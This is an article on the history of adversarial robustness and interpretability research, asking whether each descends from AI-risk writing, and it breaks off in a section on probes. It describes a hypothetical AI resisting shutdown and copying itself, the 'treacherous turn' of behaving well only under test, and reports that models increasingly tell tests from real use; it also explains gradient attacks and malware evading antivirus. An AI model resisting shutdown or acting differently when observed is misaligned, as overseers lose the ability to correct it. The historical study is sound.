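# AI safety research programs that began outside AI-risk writing

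## What it means for a research program to descend from AI-risk writing

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of unintended goals. Three of its largest areas today are adversarial robustness, mechanistic interpretability and model evaluation. Accounts of the field's origins disagree. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk of human extinction. They list interpretability among the techniques that emerged after other researchers turned those worries into a technical agenda. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that AI safety extends an older engineering tradition concerned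 with the soundness of aircraft, the safety of medicines and the security of computer networks.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Roytburg and Miller trace the field's concerns and institutions, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh trace its problems and techniques, and a field can take its concerns from one place and its techniques from another. The answer also depends on how AI safety is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Defining the field that way makes its descent from writing about catastrophe true by definition, without any examination of the research on robustness or interpretability.

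### Classical AI-risk writing

Classical AI-risk writing is the literature up to 2015 that argued that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe. Its central argument rests on two claims that Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones, because staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources help with almost anything. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gave the example of a robot that values only playing chess. It can't play if it is unplugged, so it will resist, and it will also try to copy itself to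 other machines and steal resources, all without malice. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. They also discussed the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines able to improve their own design could soon far surpass human intelligence, which would give people little time to correct a mistake.

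Few people wrote about AI risk. In a draft of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) reported finding no major works on the subject to cite. Much of the literature came from the nonprofit he had founded, later named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The best-known statement is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage's review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), the topic had previously appeared mostly in conference papers (such as Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008)), edited volumes and journalistic books. The review also records doubts from the time. The economist Robin Hanson thought innovation was too widely spread for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who later chaired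 an international report on AI safety, suspected that AI research might hit a wall of complexity.

The research these writers proposed looked little like today's. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's technical agenda. The largest part of it covered four topics: how an ideal agent should make decisions, how to reason about logical claims without the computing power to settle them, how an agent can model a world that includes itself, and how to reason about agents smarter than oneself. None of these topics is specific to neural networks. Omohundro had told the 2008 audience that the argument held for both neural nets and theorem provers, and Yudkowsky had compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy. In July 2016, after the classical period had ended, MIRI's post *New paper* (2016) announced a second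 agenda, on machine learning, which would take about half of the institute's time.

Still, the classical texts contain reasons for some of the later work. Yudkowsky and colleagues observed that nobody could tell from inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but that an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. This is an argument for looking inside a system, though they gave no technique for doing so. The classical writers mostly offered warnings about testing. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well in its test environment while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win, so excellent test results don't rule out disaster. Soares and Fallenstein gave a more modest example. An automated search procedure assigned to build an oscillator turned the tracks on its circuit board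 into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

### How a neural network works

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers. For an image classifier, the input is the brightness of each pixel and the output is a score for each label, such as "cat" or "truck". The calculation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its *activations*. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

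*Training* sets a network's weights. Developers choose a *loss*, a formula whose value grows as the output gets further from the right answer. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up a little. Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a network with a single weight *w* might output *w* times its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 10 and the weight starts at 3, the output is 6 and the squared-error loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising the weight lowers the loss. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient moves the weight to 3.8, the output to 7.6 and the loss to 5.76. Training a large model adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way. No programmer decides what a given weight is for, so a network can perform well without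 its developers being able to explain how.

A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. To generate text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. Developers train the model further, for instance to follow instructions or to refuse certain requests.

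### The three research programs

Adversarial robustness is the study of *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. An adversarial example might be a photograph that a classifier mislabels after changes to its pixels too small for a person to notice. Researchers build attacks that find these inputs and defenses against them, such as *adversarial training*, which trains a model on worst-case altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. Attacks on language models are often prompts worded to extract an answer that the model would normally refuse to give.

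Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behavior by the computations inside it. They look for *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and *circuits*, which are connected sets of features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a particular combination of many activations rather than a single one. A good explanation would let researchers predict what the model will do if they change one of its parts.

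Evaluation measures what models can do and how they behave. Its basic tool is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A persistent concern is *construct validity*, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure. A chemistry exam, for example, may measure memory for textbooks better than laboratory skill. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, a difficulty close to the one Bostrom described.

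### Ancestry of method, motive and support

Whether one of these programs descends from classical AI-risk writing depends on which kind of ancestry is meant. *Ancestry of method* is where the program's techniques and formal definitions came from. *Ancestry of motive* is the reasons its founders gave for doing the work. *Ancestry of support* is the people, institutions and money that made it grow.

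A research program's method, motive and funding can have different origins, as an invented case shows. In 2010 a computer-vision group wants to know why its bird classifier fails on some photographs. The group covers one patch of a photograph at a time with a gray square and records how far the score for the right species drops, which shows which parts of the picture the classifier depends on. In 2017 a graduate student who has read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* starts to worry about models that behave well only when tested. She applies the vision group's procedure to a language model, blanking out words instead of patches, to see whether its answers depend on hints that it is being tested. Four years later a charity devoted to reducing catastrophic risk pays for twelve researchers to extend her work. The method came from computer vision, the motive from AI-risk writing and the funding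 from safety philanthropy. A historian who read only the student's equations would find no sign of Bostrom's influence. If she had been an engineer debugging a product, the method and the later funding could have been the same, but her motive would have had nothing to do with catastrophe.

In practice, researchers' motives are often incompletely recorded. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 research directions that might help prevent human extinction. They noted that most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, and that researchers are more likely to explain their work by the smaller problems, to keep it concrete. They also thought that associations with science fiction put some academics off the subject. So someone worried about superintelligence may have written a paper that mentions only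 image classifiers. A method's usefulness against AI risk is also poor evidence of why anyone developed it, since Critch and Krueger expected people to pursue many of the 29 directions for reasons entirely unrelated to existential safety.

Funding also makes a program's origins harder to trace, because it changes who joins and what they call their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who blamed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks considers the surge misguided, which may bias his explanation. But Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a similar explanation, more cheerfully, for why academics in language processing had taken up the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." When researchers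 join a program for such reasons, their arrival is evidence of its support but only weak evidence of where it began.

### Origin and leverage

A program's ancestry does not establish how much anyone's work mattered. *Leverage* is how much a unit of effort changed safety outcomes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose the charity's twelve researchers work for two years, or 24 person-years, and produce a reliable test for models that behave differently under observation. If the rest of the world would have needed three more years to produce the test, each person-year brought it forward by a month and a half. If another laboratory was only one year behind, each person-year brought it forward by half a month. The researchers' work is identical in both cases, but its leverage is three times greater in the first because others would have taken three times as long to produce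 the test.

Originating an idea is therefore different from changing the outcome, though people often confuse the two. The vision group originated the covering technique, but the technique is simple, and somebody else would probably have thought of it soon. The charity contributed no ideas but may have made a larger difference. *Superintelligence* also made a difference if the student would otherwise have gone into another field. If the technique, the student and the money were each necessary, each can be credited with the whole result, so the shares of credit need not add up to 100 percent.

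Soares and Fallenstein reasoned similarly when they chose what MIRI should study. They restricted their agenda to problems that were tractable, specific to aligned systems, unsafe to hand over to AI systems, and "uncrowded". They called program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software does what it should, "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but left it out primarily because an active community was already working on it. If classical authors are missing from the robustness literature, they did not do that work, but they may have thought either that it was unimportant or that others were already doing it well.

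### Kinds of evidence

Some gaps in the evidence come from how researchers collect their data. Roytburg and Miller analyzed co-authorship instead of citations, which they consider a noisy signal of how ideas are received. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched databases of mainly peer-reviewed work and added some influential preprints, but left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of AI risk happens. A count based on such a search will tend to miss the literature whose influence is disputed.

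| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Founding papers | Which techniques and definitions a program took over, and from which field | Unstated motives; whether someone else would soon have written the same paper |
| Counts of papers and citations | How large a topic is, when it grew, where its authors publish | Why the authors chose it; influence through forums and conversation |
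| Co-author networks | Which communities work together | Influence through reading alone |
| Founders' testimony and careers | Motives, and who persuaded whom | Motives free of hindsight; the origin of a technique |
| Grants | Who paid, how much and when | What would have happened without the money |
| Experiments | Whether a method works on a problem that AI-risk writers described | Where the method came from; whether developers use it |
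| Developers' safety documents | Which methods enter decisions about releasing a model | How far each method changed the decision |
| Numerical estimates of contribution | What follows from stated assumptions about leverage | The history in which the work never happened |

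## Founding papers of adversarial robustness research

Two groups of researchers founded the study of adversarial examples, and at first they took little notice of each other. Computer-security researchers started in 2004 with spam filters, which spammers were already trying to evade for money. Deep-learning researchers, who train neural networks with many layers, found the same weakness in 2013 while trying to understand image classifiers.

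### Spam filters, 2004 to 2007

A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025), a lecture that looks back on twenty years of research, gives an example. A stock tip contains "start", with a weight of 2, and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year", with a weight of 1 each, so the total is 6 and the filter blocks it. The spammer then writes "St4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter doesn't recognize, and adds "campus", which has a weight of −4. The total falls to 3 − 4 = −1 and the message gets through, though a person can still read it.

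In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data don't change in response to the algorithm. But spammers change their messages to evade filters, and the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding the filters by hand. Dalvi and colleagues modeled the problem as a game and derived the classifier that does best against an adversary who also plays optimally. They had fraud, network intrusion and counter-terrorism in mind as well as spam. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that real attackers don't know a filter's weights. They devised efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about a linear filter to evade it, and demonstrated them on real spam data.

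In their review *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) credit Marco Barreno and colleagues with the first broad classification of attacks on machine learning, in the 2006 paper *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* The classification separates attacks that corrupt the training data from attacks that alter the inputs to a trained model. Later versions also sort attacks by whether they aim to evade a detector, make a system useless to its legitimate users, or extract private information. In 2007, NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments for computer security.

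These researchers said they were motivated by ordinary concerns about crime and security. Whether they cited AI-risk writing matters less for papers this early, because there was little of it to cite.

### The two discoveries of 2013

In early 2013, researchers had some reason to think that more complicated classifiers were safe. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built detectors for malicious PDF files and attacked them as aggressively as they could. Their attack succeeded half the time against a linear classifier but only 0.025 percent of the time against a nonlinear one, according to Biggio's lecture. They suspected that the nonlinear calculation was too hard for an attacker to reverse.

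Both men then worked with Biggio, Corona and colleagues on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), which showed that an attacker can evade a classifier without working backwards. The classifier computes a score *g*(*x*) for a file *x* and calls the file malicious if the score is positive. At each step, the attacker calculates the gradient of the score with respect to the file's properties and changes the file slightly to lower the score. If the altered file is too far from the original, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point before continuing.

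In the main experiment by Biggio and colleagues, each PDF was represented by counts of about 100 keywords in its internal structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file. Five to ten additions got almost any malicious file past a linear classifier. An attacker who didn't know the classifier's weights could do nearly as well by training a substitute on only 100 files and designing the attack against it. Small neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their scores were almost flat around many malicious files and the gradient gave no useful direction. Biggio and colleagues got around this by adding a term to the attack's objective that rewarded files for resembling legitimate ones. They also suggested adding the attack files to the training set as a defense.

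In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same kind of weakness in much larger networks. They had set out to learn what the parts of a network represent. Along the way they looked for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label:

minimize ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel still in its valid range

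Here *f* is the classifier, *l* is the wrong label and ‖*r*‖ is the size of the change. An exact answer is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues used a standard optimization method to find an approximate one. This method worked on every image they tried. AlexNet, the network that had won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, correctly recognized a series of photographs but labeled them all "ostrich" after changes that people could hardly see. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered images "adversarial examples".

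Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes designed to fool a network did far more damage than random noise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, such changes averaged about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) and reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable for people, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly. The errors also carried over from one network to another. They split the training images in half and trained a network on each half. When they altered test images to fool the first network and enlarged the changes to 0.1, the second network got 43 percent of them wrong, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise of the same size. The errors therefore could not be due only to one network or one set of training images.

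The two papers appeared within months of each other, and both used the gradient to alter the input instead of the weights. Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confident mistake within a fixed distance of the original input, while Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest mistake. Biggio's paper considered a more realistic attacker, who had limited knowledge and had to keep the altered file working. Szegedy's result was more surprising because it showed that changes nobody would notice could make the best image classifiers of the day fail. Szegedy's paper cites none of the decade of earlier work on spam and malware, and Biggio describes it as an independent rediscovery.

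### Why small changes have large effects

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A classifier adds up a very large number of inputs, so tiny changes to them can produce a large change in the total.

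Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker may shift each input by at most 0.05. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative weight. Each shift adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the score, so all 1,000 together add 5. With only ten inputs, the same attack would add 0.05. Random noise is much less harmful because most of the shifts cancel out. If the attacker chose the direction of each of the 1,000 shifts by tossing a coin, the score would typically move by only about 0.16.

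Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs are close to it, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. The same attack should therefore work on them. It became known as the *fast gradient sign method*:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*)

In this formula ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. This takes one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had needed a slow search for each image. With ε at 0.25, a network that misclassified about 1 percent of ordinary digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered ones, with an average confidence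 of 97.6 percent.

The speed of the attack made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on ordinary and altered digits equally, and kept generating new altered digits as the network changed. The error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, while training on random changes of the same size left the rate at 86.2 percent. Error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.84 percent in one comparison, and much of the paper is about this benefit rather than defense.

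### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated precisely what adversarial training is supposed to achieve:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The weights are θ, the image is *x*, its correct label is *y*, and *S* is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The developer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss after that change low, on average over the data (the E). If the resulting loss is small enough for every image, no allowed change can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses to search for one.

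The linear example shows how adversarial training changes what a classifier learns. The attacker in that example can lower any score by 5 points. If positive scores are correct, an image with a score of 3 drops to −2 and is misclassified. Suppose a second classifier also gives the image a score of 3 but uses only 200 of the inputs, still with weights of size 0.1. The attacker can now lower the score by only 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 point, to 2, which is still correct. The two classifiers have the same loss on the original image, so ordinary training doesn't favor the second one, but adversarial training does because it minimizes the loss after the attack.

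Nobody knows an efficient way to solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent*, which takes several small gradient-sign steps from a random starting point and returns to the allowed set after each one. They ran this attack from 100,000 starting points on each of several images, and for each image it kept ending at nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The evidence is suggestive but not a proof, and they said that their experiments didn't rule out inputs with higher loss that gradients fail to find.

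"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The adversarially trained network got 87.3 percent of ordinary photographs right and 45.8 percent under the strongest attack tried. The paper called that robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, since the same kind of network scored 95.2 percent on them after ordinary training. Training only against the one-step attack didn't work at this strength, because the networks learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to the multi-step one.

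The mathematics was older than deep learning. Mądry and colleagues traced the min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on it in 1939 and 1945. They justified their training procedure with a theorem by John Danskin, whose 1967 book applied min-max theory to the allocation of weapons. Security researchers had already used min-max methods too. Biggio and colleagues cited *Nightmare at test time*, a 2006 paper on training classifiers to withstand the loss of their most useful inputs.

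### Stated motives and citations

| Paper | Reason given for the work | Main sources of the technique | Works cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Criminals evade spam filters and malware detectors | Security engineering, earlier work on evasion, gradient descent | 26 |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | To understand what neural networks learn | Computer vision, numerical optimization | 13 |
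| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | To explain the errors and train better networks | Neural-network training methods | 19 |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | To secure classifiers used in cars, face recognition and malware detection | Robust optimization, statistics | 29 |

None of the 87 entries in these four reference lists is a work on AI risk. This absence is more significant than it would have been in 2004, because Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers were available by 2013 and *Superintelligence* had been out for three years when Mądry and colleagues wrote their paper.

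The papers' reference lists show that every important ingredient of their methods came from security, optimization or machine learning. The lists are weaker evidence about motive, because researchers may explain such work in terms of smaller problems, a habit Critch and Krueger described.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, one of the field's founders, wrote in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that much of the research on small changes to inputs began without a security motive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended their version as a toy problem on which progress would be easy to measure, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues added that, by 2018, the best solutions had not carried over.

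### The dispute over realistic attackers

By 2018, well over fifty papers had proposed defenses under roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Many presented this as a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling case.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" gives examples of attackers who have no need to keep their changes to an image small. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright detector, and their viewers will put up with it. Spammers who send their message as an image make the image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble.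 The usual way of measuring a small change is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it counts as a large change because so many pixel values are different.

Gilmer and colleagues also argued that a defense can make a system easier to attack. An attacker who is free to choose any input can submit ordinary photographs until the system misclassifies one. The defended CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7 percent of ordinary photographs, compared with 4.8 percent for the undefended network. A defense may also work only against the changes it was built for. Mądry and colleagues had published their digit classifier as a challenge, and nobody had yet broken it under the original rules. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the rules, altered the background of each digit as much as they liked, and reduced the classifier's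 accuracy to zero. In another test, they drew a random line across the digit, which typically produced an error within six tries.

Goodfellow disagreed with part of this and explained why in the paper itself. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models, and that adversarial examples are easy to exploit in all three ways. On this view, developers should estimate how often attacks will occur and choose a model accordingly. In one comparison, a defended model was the better choice only if at least 7.1 percent of inputs came from an attacker of the assumed kind. Goodfellow also defended work on tiny changes to inputs as basic research that might help security later.

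The criticism is convincing against papers that claimed to protect real systems, and Goodfellow's reply doesn't really dispute that. It is weaker against the older security research, which Gilmer and colleagues partly exempted. The 2013 PDF attack, for example, used only changes that an attacker could make to a working file, though its cap on the number of added keywords was still somewhat artificial. The episode is also a reason to be careful about inferring researchers' motives from their introductions. If dozens of papers mentioned attackers that nobody had identified, some researchers were probably following a convention.

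### The dispute over what adversarial examples are

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples come largely from the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image. If adversarial examples came from defects in training instead, a better training method might remove them without reducing accuracy.

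They made the idea precise for a problem with two labels, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number. It is *useful* if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, meaning that it is correlated with the right label. It is *robust* if it remains useful after the attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each image. A useful, non-robust feature is correlated with the label on ordinary images, but the correlation disappears or even reverses under attack.

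Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment tested whether a classifier could learn from such features alone. They slightly altered every image in the CIFAR-10 training set so that an ordinary classifier would put it in a chosen wrong class, then labeled it as that class. For example, a photograph might be labeled "cat" even though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless, the new classifier would have learned nothing useful and scored about 10 percent. When they chose the wrong labels at random, it scored 63.3 percent, compared with 95.3 percent after training on the original data.

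In a harder version, each category always received the same wrong label, so every dog was labeled a cat. Anything the classifier learned from the visible shapes would lead it to the wrong answer on a normal photograph, but it still scored 43.7 percent. The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with considerable resistance to attack.

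Some visible information may have leaked into the relabeled images. Gabriel Goh measured the leak in the random-label version and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. It can't explain the fixed-label result, where visible information lowers accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran showed a more serious limit by constructing adversarial examples that don't use helpful features and that a classifier can't learn from. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and said their claim was that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, which is weaker than their paper's title suggests.

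Later papers have mostly questioned what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test. If non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. That division fits the evidence from both Ilyas and Nakkiran. It also means that no single remedy is likely to be enough, since better training may remove a bug, but a non-robust feature disappears only if the classifier stops using information that helps it classify ordinary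 images.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to a geometric "misalignment" between the measure of distance used to limit an attacker's changes to an image and the measure implied by the classifier's features. AI safety researchers use the same word for systems with the wrong goals, but the shared term isn't evidence that the paper drew on AI-risk writing.

### How the field tells its history

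Biggio's October 2025 lecture includes the statement "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!" Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at a conference that year, and many later authors treated it as the beginning of the field. Biggio and Roli had already called this the main misconception about the field. Biggio has an interest in the matter, since his own 2012 and 2013 papers feature prominently in his timeline, but the publication dates support him.

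The lecture nevertheless divides the story into a decade before and a decade after adversarial examples, which makes the deep-learning paper the turning point. That is reasonable, since Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in only two years. Deep-learning researchers were slow to acknowledge the earlier work. The 2017 version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues doesn't cite the 2013 evasion paper, but two years later Ilyas and colleagues at the same university cited it alongside Szegedy's. The argument over priority is between computer security and deep learning, and Biggio's timeline contains no AI-risk writing.

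Biggio describes the research of 2004 to 2024 as toy problems with a clear mathematical formulation, and sees "still small progress after 20+ years". He blames this on the difficulty of testing defenses. Researchers have often taken an attack's failure as evidence of a strong defense when the attack itself was faulty. Gilmer and colleagues had already counted 18 proposed defenses that later work found to be weaker than first reported. Biggio and his collaborators have since repaired faulty attacks on several more, and in one case the measured accuracy under attack fell from 94 percent to zero. Research on attacks has made more practical progress. Biggio's group added harmless-looking sections to malicious Windows programs, and the altered programs got past some commercial antivirus products.

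## Founding papers of mechanistic interpretability

Adversarial robustness and mechanistic interpretability began with some of the same people. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples while studying what the parts of a network represent. Two of the paper's seven authors had already published separate work on that question, in the form of methods for visualizing *neurons*, the units whose outputs make up a layer's activations. Dumitru Erhan proposed one in 2009, and Rob Fergus released another with Matthew Zeiler in November 2013, a month before the paper on adversarial examples appeared. Later researchers added techniques from language processing, statistics and neuroscience. The name "mechanistic interpretability" dates only from 2020.

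### Early studies of small networks

Attempts to understand neural networks are much older than deep learning, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analyzed which functions particular kinds of network could represent. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described *distributed representations*, in which a pattern across many neurons, rather than a single dedicated neuron, stands for a concept. Hinton also showed that year that a network can learn such representations, and that its neurons can come to encode properties a person would recognize.

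Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study examined a network that read sentences one word at a time. He used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the network's activations varied most, then tracked the activations along those directions as each word came in. In the 1990s, C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others went further and extracted finite state automata from similar networks. An automaton is a list of states with rules for moving between them, so this was already an attempt to rewrite a trained network as an explicit procedure.

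None of this work responded to AI-risk writing, which hardly existed then. Under the definition that Barez and colleagues use, a mechanistic analysis must examine a model's internals and test causal claims by changing those internals. Much of the early work does not meet this definition, so the early papers are better described as precursors of the field than as its first examples. Elman, for example, plotted activations but did not test what they caused.

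### Feature visualization

In the 1950s the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its brain, to find out what made each cell fire. Researchers who study an artificial network can also use the gradient to construct an image that activates a neuron. Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues did this in 2009 by repeating one small step:

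*x* ← *x* + η · ∇*a*(*x*)

Here *x* is the image, *a*(*x*) is the activation of the chosen neuron, ∇*a*(*x*) is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and η sets the step size. Many adversarial attacks use the same calculation with the loss in place of the neuron's activation.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tried to explain why AlexNet classified images so well and how to improve it. Without an explanation, designers could only proceed by trial and error. To see what pattern had caused an activation, they set all the others in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, back to the pixels. Neurons in the second layer responded to corners and edges, the third layer to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. One fifth-layer feature responded to photographs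 that seemed to have little in common, and the method showed that it depended on the grass in the background.

The pictures also showed faults in AlexNet's design. Its first layer detected very coarse and very fine patterns but few in between, and the large steps it took when scanning the image distorted the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus used smaller filters and steps, and the network classified images more accurately.

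In a separate test, they covered parts of photographs with a gray square. Hiding a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it changed the classifier's answer to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to lettering, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. A feature can therefore be very active without mattering much to the answer. Later researchers tried to solve this problem by intervening inside the network.

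In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) went back to optimizing an image from scratch. They found that without constraints, the procedure produces noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing recognizable, and they connected this noise to adversarial examples. One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Another is to penalize fine-grained detail. But if researchers force the image to look like a natural photograph, they may not know which parts came from the network and which from the constraint.

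A single picture can also mislead. One neuron seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several pictures at once, using an objective that favored differences between them, and these suggested that the neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it included a spoon with a similar color and texture.

*Feature Visualization* gives a general reason for this work, a growing sense that people need to be able to interpret neural networks. None of its 19 references is about AI risk.

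### Probes

Visualization helps when researchers don't know what a neuron responds to. If they already have a question, such as whether a layer contains the grammatical role of a word, they can train a *probe*. This is a simple classifier that takes the layer's activations *h* as its input:

*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, *W* and *b*, not the model's. If the probe predicts grammatical roles well on new sentences, the layer's activations contain that information in a form that a simple classifier can use.

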